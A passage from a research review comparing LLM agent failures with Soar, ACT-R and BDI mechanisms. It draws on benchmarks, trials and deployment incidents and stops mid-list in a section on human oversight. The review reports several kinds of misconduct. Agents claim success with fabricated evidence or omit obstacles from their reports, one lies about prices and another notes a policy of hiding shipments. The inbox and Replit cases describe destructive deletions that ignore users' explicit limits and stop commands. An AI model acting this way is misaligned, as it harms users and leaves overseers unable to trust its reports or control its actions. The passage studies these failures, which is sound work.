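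Agents often fail to look for a skill during a task. In *Skill-Use* (2026), the main drop came as the number of skills rose from 1 to 10, with little further change up to 30. In most failed runs, the agent used no skill rather than the wrong one. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026) found that agents loaded fewer skills as libraries grew, yet the same models picked out 74 percent of the relevant skills when choosing was their only task. Li and Laird's delivery robot had a similar problem with forgotten goals.

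A larger skill library hurts some agents but not others. In *SkillOps* (2026), one agent succeeded on 51 percent of tasks with 200 skills and 52 percent with 2,000, while another lost about 4 percentage points for each additional thousand skills. What the agent stores also matters. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o built up many narrow skills and seldom reused them, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex kept a smaller library and used it more.

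None of these experiments measured all the quantities in Minton's formula, so they can't show when a skill adds more work than it saves. The closest figures come from Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, whose agents averaged 10.2 model calls per task with stored lessons and 9.5 with raw records. They don't report the number of calls for agents without stored memory.

### Policies for keeping and deleting

Better management can make a store useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues avoided collapse by storing separate numbered items, each with a count of how often it had helped or harmed. A model proposes small changes, and ordinary code merges them. Their agents outperformed strong alternatives by an average of 10.6 percent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues later compared this and similar methods with raw records. Some version of the records did best in five of the seven comparisons, and lessons did best in the other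 two.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou kept only raw records and wrote new advice for each task, which the scaffold deleted afterwards. A selector learned whether to show the agent the raw records or turn them into examples to imitate, a plan, or warnings drawn from failures. It favoured options that had worked on similar and recent tasks, and gave a bonus to options it had rarely tried. This resembles the Generative Agents score, but uses actual results instead of the model's guess about importance. Across nine combinations of model and task, agents with this method succeeded 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 53.5 percent with raw records alone and 49 percent with stored lessons. Without memory, they averaged about 41 percent, so stored lessons still helped overall.

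Keeping the advice after each task lowered success in all four settings tested, by 3 to 28 points. In one test, even lessons that GPT-5.5 had vetted reduced success from 56 to 44 percent. Fresh advice can take the current task into account, which fits Soar's emphasis on conditions. But deleting advice after each task also prevents its direct reuse and keeps the store smaller.

Selective deletion also helped. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had led to poor results when used earlier, much as PRODIGY discarded rules with negative estimated value. Accuracy rose from 38.9 to 42.7 percent on health records and from 63.3 to 67.7 percent on network attacks. These gains depended on judging results against the correct answers. When a model judged the results instead, the same policy lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7 to 53.1 percent.

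The results of deleting rarely retrieved records depended less on the judge. This policy cut the health-records store from 1,012 entries to 302 without reducing accuracy. It could be dangerous for the coding agent, however, because if a note about the production database went unused for months, the scaffold would delete it before the one task that required it.

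## Observations of long runs and deployed agents

The experiments so far changed one thing in what an agent reads and held the rest constant. Other researchers watch agents do whole jobs and record where they go wrong. These observations show which failures occur in realistic work, the order of events, and how common each failure is among the runs examined. They seldom show causes, because longer runs tend to combine harder tasks, more of the agent's own mistakes and more compaction. The people who label a failed run also know how it ended, so they may judge a step to be a fatal mistake when it would have looked harmless in a successful run.

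### Counting types of failure

The best-known classification of failures covers systems in which several LLM agents work on one job by messaging each other. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) defined 14 types of failure after studying about 150 runs closely, then labelled 1,642 runs from seven such systems. Their human coders reached a kappa of 0.88, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model that did much of the labelling reached 0.77.

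| Failure | Share of all failures labelled | Nearest prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | Soar: a stuck agent without an impasse signal repeats itself |
| Not knowing when to stop | 12.4% | Soar, if the agent has no rule for recognising that it is done |
| Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% | ACT-R: agents skip steps once they meet the main goal |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | ACT-R, if only the last steps were missing |
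| Losing the conversation history | 2.8% | Goal loss |

The match with ACT-R is poor. These labels don't record whether an agent had met its main goal when it skipped a step. An agent that stops early may have abandoned the main job halfway through. An agent that doesn't know when to stop has the opposite problem, since it keeps working after the job is done.

Successful agents also repeat steps, so repetition alone is weak evidence for Soar. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same labels to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition appeared in 71 percent of successful runs and 59 percent of failed ones. Some repetition is therefore just the agent exploring or waiting for something to finish. A repeated step would be evidence of an unnoticed impasse only if the agent already had reason to think the step was futile.

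Annotators also agree more on where a run went wrong than on what kind of error it was. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked the critical step in each failed run. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.91 on customer-service tasks and 0.67 on longer coding tasks, although the second figure excludes runs where no two of them picked the same step. They reached only fair agreement on the category of error. This makes ACT-R and Soar harder to test, because their predictions are mostly about the kind of error.

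### How a coding agent's run is lost

A later classification, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), follows failures over time. It covers runs by seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Of the 1,794 complete runs, 1,184 failed. For each failed run, coders marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. Agreement between coders (kappa) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 on the main labels, but both coders started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, so some of their agreement may come from correcting the same text.

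The median failed run lasted 27 steps, and its decisive error came at step 7. The agent then had a median of one step in which to correct the error. Visible signs of trouble first appeared at about step 16. In one example, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed the command had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and discovered the mistake at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no project there.

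Soar would not have detected this mistake through an impasse, because the agent's beliefs were complete and consistent but false. Such false premises caused 30.7 percent of the failures, more than any other type of error. Missing knowledge, which is closer to what Soar detects, caused 24 percent. Another 14.9 percent began when the agent ignored or forgot a stated requirement, a category that combines goal drift with goal loss.

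What agents did after the run was lost fits Soar better:

| Main behaviour once the run was lost | Share of failed runs | Median further steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped soon afterwards | 18% | 2 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Ran checks that could not change the result | 28% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 8 |

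About half of these runs repeated themselves, guessed or reported success, as Soar predicts, if repairing the wrong problem counts as guessing. But that prediction is broad, and the dataset has no group of agents with an impasse signal for comparison. Fabrication appeared at some point in 26 percent of failed runs, which is more often than the table suggests. In 84 percent of those cases it began at or after the point where the run was lost, so it was usually a response to failure rather than the cause.

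Error signals appeared in 74 percent of successful runs and 72 percent of failed ones. When signals appeared, the agents responded to at least one in 92 percent of the successful runs but only 37 percent of the failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends on acting on the signals. Some of the gap comes from sorting runs by outcome, since a run in which the agent fixed its mistake is likely to succeed. Still, the gap is consistent with the idea that agents give an error message no special treatment when it arrives as one tool result among many.

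The missing signal would be hard for a scaffold to generate. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run and judge whether the run was already lost. Given only the task's name, it identified 18 percent of the lost runs. Given the task's requirements as well, it identified 29 percent, and its detection rate for ignored requirements rose from 3 to 22 percent. A simple counter of failed commands, like the one in the proposed test of Soar's prediction, would therefore miss most of these failures, so the program monitoring the agent also needs to be given the goal.

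### Rules that stay in the context without effect

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) distinguish a rule that the agent can no longer read from one that it can read but breaks, which most classifications don't do. They collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, mainly with GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They use "memory limitation" for cases where the scaffold has cut or shortened the text, and "catastrophic forgetting" for cases where the text is still there but the agent doesn't act on it. These are close to goal loss and goal drift, respectively.

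One of Wang, Bai and colleagues' examples of drift closely resembles the database rule. A user tells the agent never to touch the part of a database that holds payments. Later, during a cleanup, the agent proposes dropping an index on the payments tables, although the instruction is still in its history. They attribute such cases to inattention, but the log isn't enough to establish that, because an agent that copied its earlier cleanup steps, or for which "clean up" had become the stronger goal, would leave the same record.

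Their frequencies are also uncertain. Two experts labelled 40 failed runs and reached a kappa of 0.61. A language model then labelled the rest, after agreeing with one of the experts at 0.84. Memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions together made up 27.5 percent of the failures. The paper concludes that planning and memory errors dominate as tasks get longer, but its main breakdown can't show this shift because it pools tasks of every length.

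Wang, Bai and colleagues also apply their labels to incidents with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to their email and other accounts. In one incident, people got two agents to relay messages to each other, and the exchange went on indefinitely. Soar would not reach an impasse here either, because each incoming message makes a reply the obvious next action.

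### A simulated vending machine

Tasks that take thousands of steps show what happens after the first mistake. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine. It emails suppliers, orders stock, fills the machine, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. No single step is difficult. The agent reads only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 each did five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218, yet in its worst run it sold nothing. One person tried the task for five hours and ended with $844.

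Backlund and Petersson asked whether agents broke down because their context had filled up. For each model, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the history reached its limit. The correlation was only 0.167, and they concluded that a full context doesn't explain the breakdowns.

That number is weak support, because it depends on a single model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and didn't fill its context until day 111. The correlation across the other eight models is about 0.81. That higher figure doesn't prove the opposite either, because a model that does less each day fills its context later and may also take longer to make its first serious mistake. Three models stopped selling within a week after their context filled, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for another 51 days.

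Two other results count more heavily against a simple memory limit. When Backlund and Petersson varied how much history GPT-4o mini could read, it did worse with 60,000 tokens than with 10,000. They also read the logs and found that most breakdowns began in the same way:

1. The agent orders stock and receives an email with an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, it assumes that the goods have arrived. They may not come until later in the day.
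3. It tries to fill the machine and gets an error, because the goods aren't in storage.
4. It looks for some other explanation and pursues that instead of checking again later.

Claude 3.5 Haiku concluded that a supplier had cheated it and sent daily threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Both agents detected that they were blocked but misdiagnosed the problem, as agents did in the coding runs where they repaired the wrong one.

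Soar would help at only one point in this sequence. If its rules treated the delivery date as proof of delivery, it would form the same false belief and keep it, because the date had passed. But failing to fill the machine would produce an impasse, and the resulting substate would keep the emails about the supposed crime separate from running the business.

The worst run by o3-mini looks more like imitation. After a similar mistake about a delivery, the model began writing that it was moving to the next day instead of calling the tool that advances the day. It did this for about 1,300 messages, until the simulation ended. Once the context contained a few such messages, copying them would be enough to continue the pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover from a long breakdown. It reread a delivery email, noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to restock, and started selling again.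 In ACT-R, the date would count as a cue, but the model had seen the same email before without responding to it.

### Current models complete the year

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, now uses a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in which suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt and customers demand refunds. Agents run the business for a full simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515. The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no decline, whereas every model in the original test did much less after about 120 days. The newer version also has better tools for notes and reminders and states the scoring more clearly, so these changes may explain some of the improvement.

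A low score no longer implies that an agent lost track of its task. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, four times what GPT-6 Astra made. Since the leading agents work steadily to the end, much of that gap probably comes from how well they buy and sell. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It recognised the test, remembered details from the paper about it, and suspected a trick when a supplier went bankrupt or a customer complained. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices. It is unclear whether its suspicion made it cautious, but nothing in this account suggests that it forgot its goal.

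Another difficulty with the logs of current models is telling a memory error from a lie. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that models misremember prices all the time. It therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 paid $1.35 per soda and, 13 steps later, told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused.

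The true price was in the context, but interference could still have caused this error, because the value-recall experiments found that models often report the wrong one of several similar values in their context. Interference is a less likely explanation when all the errors favour the agent, and it is very unlikely in another run. In that run, Opus 5.5's reasoning shows it calculating a list of prices, each about 0.79 times the real one. It then presented them as the prices its previous distributor had charged.

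Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes, as a policy, that it should hide duplicate shipments from suppliers. This shows that notes can carry forward a bad decision as easily as a bad fact, and that the agent doesn't have to make the decision again each time. The note isn't an example of memory corruption, because it is neither false nor missing a condition.

### False goals in a game of Pokémon

Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) is the best record of a clear case of corrupted notes. It describes an outside developer's project in which Gemini 2.5 Pro played Pokémon Blue. The scaffold kept a list of goals and a running summary of the game. False information about the game sometimes got into both and could take a very long time to remove, a problem Google calls "context poisoning". The model then became fixated on impossible or irrelevant goals.

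In one case, Gemini spent many hours looking for tea to give to a guard. The player needs tea to get past the guards in a later remake of the game, but the original has no such item, and its guards accept a drink from a vending machine. The false goal therefore probably came from the model's training, and the notes preserved it.

Soar's account of justifications fits part of this. The notes didn't record why the player needed tea, so failing to find any didn't undermine the goal. But the goal may not have depended on the notes, since a model that believes the guards want tea could write the same goal again without them. In a second run, the developer told Gemini to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, and Google considers that instruction at least partly successful. Deleting only the false note and checking whether the goal came back would distinguish the two explanations.

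Google also reports that once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Imitation predicts this repetition, though nobody varied context length and history separately.

### Unreported obstacles and first attempts

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention in their reports an obstacle that had blocked them, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

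In Soar's terms, the agent met an impasse and reported a result anyway. Under ACT-R, mentioning the missing file is one of the reporting steps that agents tend to skip at the end of a job. The effect of the instructions suggests that the models often had the information and didn't pass it on, which is closer to the ACT-R explanation. But that effect is just as compatible with training that rewarded reports of finished work.

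A second weakness is in open-ended work. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. None of the models met, on any task, the standard Epoch expects of its staff. On the research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and had trouble picking out the main findings.

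Wray and colleagues had expected something similar, because an LLM agent has no separate step for reconsidering its commitments. But the models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so the problem looks more like poor judgment of quality than a missing mechanism for changing plans. Adding a step for reconsideration might change very little if the agent still rates its first draft as the best available.

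### The deleted inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described the best-known OpenClaw accident in her own posts. By her account, it went as follows:

1. For some weeks, her agent managed a small test inbox and followed her instructions.
2. She then gave it her real inbox. It was to suggest what to delete or archive, and to do nothing until she approved.
3. The real inbox was much larger, and the scaffold compacted the context. Yue believes that the agent lost her instruction at this point.
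4. The agent began deleting emails. She told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on until she ran to the computer and ended the process.
5. When she asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had broken it.

Yue's explanation is plausible, and the mailbox experiment described earlier, in which Wang and colleagues re-created the accident, supports it. The instruction to wait remained in 25 of their 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing (37 percent). The sessions used only 20 random seeds, so these percentages are less precise than the number of sessions suggests.

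The experiment also makes a rival explanation credible, in which the summary changed the task as well as dropping the rule. If the summary had turned Yue's request for suggestions into an order to clean up the inbox, the agent would have been following the instructions in its context. Ordinary drift is also possible, though the agent's later confession is not evidence for it.

None of these explains why the agent ignored her messages to stop, which were new and unambiguous. The scaffold may have held them back until the agent finished its current series of actions. In that case, this part of the accident was an ordinary software problem that no theory of memory covers.

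If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, the agent's weeks of good behaviour there were also no evidence of how it would behave after compaction.

### The deleted database, July 2025

The Replit accident left a longer public record, because Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was posting about his project as it went along. He and the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave these accounts:

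1. Lemkin spent about a week building an application with Replit's agent. He then declared a code freeze and told the agent to make no changes without his permission.
2. On the ninth day, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database.
3. The agent told him that it had seen empty query results, panicked and ignored the freeze.
4. It also told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.
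5. Masad called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones automatically and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

By the agent's own account, it knew about the freeze and acted anyway, which would be goal drift. But this is another admission made after the fact, and the project had been running for more than a week, so the freeze could have dropped out of the model's context.

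The empty query results suggest a third possibility. An agent that takes an empty result to mean an empty database may conclude that rebuilding it will destroy nothing. False premises were the most common cause of failure in the coding runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, and this one could lead to the deletion even with the freeze instruction in the agent's context. The agent similarly gave a wrong answer about restoring the data when it could have checked.

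Another cause was that the agent could reach live data with a command that developers routinely use on test data. Masad's remedy, separate databases, would have made the mistake nearly harmless however it came about, but it would not have made the agent more likely to respect the freeze.

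## Trials of mechanisms borrowed from cognitive architectures

Adding a mechanism from a cognitive architecture to an agent can test whether the agent failed because it lacked that mechanism. But a new mechanism usually brings extra model calls, better instructions or more training, and any of these could help on its own. A trial is good evidence for the architecture only if the comparison agents get the same extras.

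### Which mechanisms agents already have

Fan and Lan searched 8 general agent frameworks and 42 specialised systems, as of July 2026, for the mechanisms of ten older architectures. They graded each match from 0 to 4. At 0, the old and new systems share only an idea. At 1, the agent has a similar function to call, and at 2 it stores the relevant information explicitly. At 3, a defined event makes the program act on that information. At 4, the results also change how the program acts in future. A checkpoint that lets a run resume after a crash gets a 2, because it doesn't identify what went wrong or determine what happens next.

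By this measure, nine of the ten architectures have a mechanism at level 3 or 4 in some modern system. Some agents learn what to keep in memory, choose a remedy based on the type of error, revise their own workflows, and ask for help when they are uncertain.

Modern systems have the parts of Soar's impasse procedure, and the gaps are mostly in how those parts connect. Shepherd can copy an earlier state of a run and try a repair there without disturbing the original, and Reflexion turns failed attempts into advice. Fan and Lan found no system that connects a typed impasse to a protected substate and a reusable solution with checked conditions. Without that connection, an agent looking for a password might edit the settings file, discover that the file wasn't the problem, and leave the edit in place.

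This survey covers what people have built. One person did the grading, so nobody knows how often a second grader would agree. The search wasn't exhaustive, and the grades don't measure performance. Fan and Lan don't claim that filling a gap would improve an agent. They do propose a useful control, in which the agent records each impasse as before but the record can't affect what happens next. If that version does equally well, a clearer error message would have been enough.

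### Looking up the remedy for an error

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) tested the first part of Soar's procedure, matching the response to the type of failure. They inserted tool errors into recorded runs and had GPT-5 write suitable recoveries, which produced more than 50,000 training examples. They also compiled a list of over 55 typical errors with remedies. When a tool fails, the trained agent finds the most similar error on the list and applies its remedy. For a server error, it waits and retries a few times. For an invalid access key, it stops and reports the problem, because retrying won't help. The coding agent should also stop and report the problem if it can't get the password for the test copy.

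The table shows how often agents recovered from errors. The critic is a rival method in which a second model checks each tool call and picks from a prepared list of remedies.

| Model | No recovery method | Critic | PALADIN without its list | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 63% | 49% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24% | 76% | 61% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 38% | 82% | 73% | 95% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 50% | 90% | 81% | 96% |

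PALADIN did best with every model, but without its list it did worse than the critic, which could consult its own list only 70 percent of the time. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from having the right remedies written down. Vuddanti and colleagues didn't give an untrained agent full use of the list, so we can't tell how much training helps an agent that already has it.

False reports of success also became rarer. Without a recovery method, Gemma falsely reported success after 71 percent of errors, compared with 27 percent with the critic and 17 percent with PALADIN. This fits Soar's prediction that a stuck agent without an impasse signal may claim to have finished.

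The test favours PALADIN, however. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries used in training, simulated the tools, and graded the agents against guidelines that specified the expected remedy, so an agent could score well by learning GPT-5's preferences. The figures for unfamiliar errors are almost all identical to those in the main test, so they add little evidence that the method generalises. The tasks were also short. Gemma needed about two steps on average without a recovery method and three with PALADIN, so the results are weak evidence about runs that last for hours.

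PALADIN also depends on the tool returning an error message. It would not have helped the agent that built a website in the wrong folder, because that agent's failed command returned none. In Soar's terms, PALADIN provides a typed impasse for one class of problems, but no protected substate and no way to add rules from experience.

### Skills with checked preconditions

Soar predicts that agents will misapply lessons that they store without conditions. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GraSP*, built a scaffold that checks the conditions. Each skill has preconditions, which must hold before the agent uses it, and effects, which should hold afterwards. The scaffold works as follows:

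1. It selects a few skills that suit the task and have worked on similar ones.
2. A model arranges them in a graph that shows which skills depend on the effects of others. "Rerun the tests", for example, depends on "add the missing column".
3. Before and after each skill, the scaffold checks the preconditions and effects.
4. If a check fails, it repairs only the affected part of the graph, for instance by correcting an argument, adding a missing step or substituting another skill.
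5. If the repair fails, it plans the rest of the task again or falls back on plain ReAct. It also uses ReAct from the start if it has little confidence in the skills.

Fan and Lan had listed this combination as missing from modern agents until they found GraSP.

Xia and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using DeepSeek V3.2 on household tasks (ALFWorld) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld):

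| Version | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct without skills | 66.4 | 69.9 |
| All skills in the prompt | 67.1 | 71.0 |
| A few relevant skills in the prompt | 74.9 | 79.6 |
| + records of past successes | 76.5 | 81.1 |
| + dependency graph | 78.4 | 82.7 |
| + local repair | 79.7 | 84.1 |
| + fallback when confidence is low | 80.6 | 84.9 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing a few relevant skills, which doesn't require a cognitive architecture. The graph, repair and fallback together added about 4 points in each environment, roughly a quarter of the total gain. Each added less than 2 points, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

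With other models the structure often helped more. Across all models and tests, GraSP beat the best alternative by an average of 6.9 points. But it gained less than one point with at least six of the eight models on InterCode, the test closest to a coding agent's work, in which the agent writes Bash commands.

GraSP's gains are unlikely to come from extra computation, since it took about 10 percent fewer steps than agents with the same skills in their prompt. However, that figure counts one model call per step and appears to leave out the calls that build the graph.

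GraSP also performed better with a crowded prompt. Agents that simply read the skills did best with about three and scored around 6 percent lower with eight. With eight skills, GraSP still scored 79.4 on ALFWorld, above the 74.9 that the other agents reached with three. This supports the idea that a growing store of skills needs a filter. It supports Soar's claim about conditions less strongly, because Xia and colleagues didn't test the same graph with the precondition checks turned off.

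### Letting Soar ask a language model

*CogRec* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses Soar as the main system and has it query DeepSeek-V3, rather than adding one of Soar's parts to an LLM agent. It recommends films and local businesses, starting from about 500 rules that the LLM wrote. If one rule favours *Dune* for its genre and another favours *The Godfather* for its rating, the tie causes an impasse. A program then turns the contents of working memory into a question for the LLM, which chooses a film and lists its reasons. Another program converts those reasons into the conditions of a new rule, which Soar keeps.

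On a standard set of film ratings, the combined system included the right film in its top ten suggestions for 31.2 percent of users, compared with 29.0 percent for the LLM alone and 5.1 percent for Soar alone with about 20 handwritten rules. The combined system also outperformed the LLM by about two percentage points on the other two datasets.

When Hu and colleagues stopped the system from saving new rules, it kept consulting the LLM at a high rate. When it could save rules, consultations fell to a low, steady level, as expected from chunking. Saving rules also improved the recommendations, which is harder to explain, because a system that consults the LLM again at every impasse should get answers of about the same quality. An LLM that kept its earlier answers as ordinary notes might also have improved, but the experiment didn't test this.

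Soar normally sets a new rule's conditions by tracing which facts a solution depended on. It can't trace an LLM's answer this way, so the conditions are only as good as the reasons the LLM gives. In one of the paper's examples, the LLM recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the user likes cyberpunk and the film is cyberpunk. The resulting rule, which the paper prints in simplified form, proposes any film whose genre matches any of the user's preferences. If two films matched, the rule would propose both and produce another tie. An overly broad rule does little harm when recommending films, but a coding agent that learned "use the vault password" this way could get into the production database.

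Recommending a film is also a short task with no prohibitions and no main goal to return to. CogRec therefore tests learning from an impasse, but it provides almost no evidence on whether substates protect an agent's goal.

### Explicit intentions

There is even less evidence on belief-desire-intention (BDI) hybrids. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes a simulated child that child helpline trainees can practise with. A BDI program controls the structure of the conversation, while an LLM interprets the trainee's messages and words the replies. The LLM made the simulation more believable and improved trainees' attitudes, but the evidence that it made them more engaged was weaker. The developers still had to design the BDI rules themselves.

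That trial added an LLM to a BDI program. To test whether missing intentions cause goal drift, researchers would have to add a BDI controller to an LLM agent and compare the result with an ordinary LLM agent.

*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes another hybrid, NatBDI, in which plans and their conditions are written in ordinary language and a language model checks whether the agent's current beliefs satisfy a condition. This reduces the work of writing rules, but a mistake in this check can now activate the wrong plan.

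Fan and Lan sketch what a complete intention would contain: the goal, the reason for it, the plan, the events that should prompt reconsideration, and who may change it. The coding agent's record might include the goal of fixing the tests, a condition that cancels the goal if the user scraps the feature, and a rule that only the user can lift the ban on touching the production database. A control agent would read the user's original instruction at every call. If it drifts no more often than the agent with the full record, the other fields aren't reducing drift.

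### A million moves of the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi allows a more direct comparison with the older theories, because people and ACT-R models have solved it too. LLMs that write out the whole solution in one call usually succeed with up to five or six disks, but their success rate drops sharply with more.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that isn't trained to reason at length before answering. The scaffold handled each move in the same way:

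1. It started a fresh context with the rules, a procedure for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move.
2. The model wrote the next move and the position that would result.
3. The scaffold discarded the answer if it was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, both of which tended to accompany errors.
4. It repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
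5. It passed the winning position to the next call.

Suppose the model is right with probability p and its wrong answers are all the same, which is the worst case for voting. If the winner needs a lead of k votes, the right answer wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of a perfect run is P raised to the power of the number of moves. If p is 0.99, a run of this length has almost no chance of being perfect without voting. Requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance to 34 percent, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99 percent. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong far less than 1 percent of the time, so a lead of three was enough.

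Voting takes extra computation, at least three calls per move. Meyerson and colleagues show that it becomes impractical if each call has to produce many moves, because two long answers seldom match exactly. Dividing the task makes voting practical. They didn't try voting with the whole history left in the context, so we can't tell from the trial how much the fresh start contributed by itself.

Because the position is kept outside the model, the model can't lose its place. Each call includes only the accepted position, so the model also can't imitate its earlier mistakes, a failure that Sinha and colleagues observed. A Soar substate similarly returns its result and discards the work behind it. However, the model, not the scaffold, still produced each new position, and the vote caught the errors.

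The agent made its million moves without having to remember any goals. The procedure in the prompt was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. This needs no subgoals, so there are none of the suspended goals that slow people down and that Altmann and Trafton's model has to retrieve.

A known procedure makes the task easy in other ways too. Every move has one right answer, so the scaffold can count votes by comparing text. A few lines describe everything that matters about the position. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the whole puzzle, and they leave open how an agent should find suitable steps when nobody supplies them. For the coding agent, someone would have to decide what to include in each call's description. If that description omits the ban on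 touching the production database, every step starts without it. Two good repairs to the same file may also look different, so counting votes would require another model to identify equivalent answers.

### When every vote is wrong

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again included the solution procedure. With n = 12, the puzzle takes only 168 moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini never solved it with one move per call alone. With voting, it succeeded in 16 percent of runs.

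The model handled most positions almost perfectly but was wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting lowers accuracy further on those positions. If the model is right 40 percent of the time and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the right answer is the first to lead by three votes only 23 percent of the time. The same problem could affect a coding agent that takes an empty query result to mean an empty database, since voting will select that assumption if most of the agent's calls make it.

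Pushkin and Abbé's remedy gives the model more context when the votes disagree. The model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, so a bad move may lead to a visible contradiction. The remedy raised o4-mini's success rate on the 168-move puzzle to 56 percent. Extreme isolation prevents errors from spreading, but it also removes information that the model could use to correct them.

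### The case for better models instead

GPT-5.2 showed the same trend more strongly. On harder versions of the puzzle, it did better when it made as many moves as it could in each call than when it made only one. After starting correctly from an easy position, it could get through positions where it failed if it had to start from them. Structure that protects a weak model from its mistakes can therefore make a stronger model perform worse.

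This is part of a broader argument against borrowing from cognitive architectures, which holds that borrowed structure is a temporary aid that developers will have to remove as models improve. Soar's designers had to build impasses and substates by hand because their system had no other way to get them. A language model can learn the same habits in training, such as restating its goal, changing course after a second failure, or keeping the user's rules in a summary. PALADIN partly supports this, since training without the list raised Gemma's recovery rate from 24 to 61 percent. Some reasoning models have also resisted self-conditioning and goal drift, and the best current models run the simulated vending business for a year without slowing down. With a context window of a million tokens, many jobs never need compaction, and developers can train models on the jobs that do.

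The argument is convincing for skills that training can reward directly, such as responding sensibly to an error message. The GraSP results are a reason for some caution even there, because on ALFWorld the added structure helped two stronger models more than it helped the weakest one. The full system added 7 points for o4-mini, the weakest model, but 9 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both did much better than o4-mini with the skills alone.

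The argument is least convincing for rules that have disappeared from the context. Reasoning can't recover the user's ban on touching the production database if nothing the model reads mentions it. A longer window only postpones compaction, and training on compaction will preserve such rules only if it rewards preserving them. Salle and colleagues found that task scores can hold up even when summaries omit the rules, so a developer who trained on task scores alone might not notice the loss. Copying the rule back after each compaction takes little compute and works with weak and strong models alike, though it draws little from Soar or ACT-R.

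None of these trials used a model from the second half of 2026. To test whether training has replaced a mechanism, researchers could run several generations of models on the same long tasks, with and without the mechanism, using the same total number of tokens for both versions. If the benefit shrinks towards zero in newer models, training has replaced the mechanism. The answer may well differ between mechanisms, and a list of remedies for common errors would probably become unnecessary long before a protected copy of the user's rules.

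## Which failures matter for human oversight

People who oversee an agent rarely read everything it does. They check whether the task got done, skim the final report, and search the log if something looks wrong. The worst failures are not necessarily the most common, but they get past all of these checks and cause harm that nobody can repair.

### Five tests for ranking failures

- Does task performance fall, so that someone notices?
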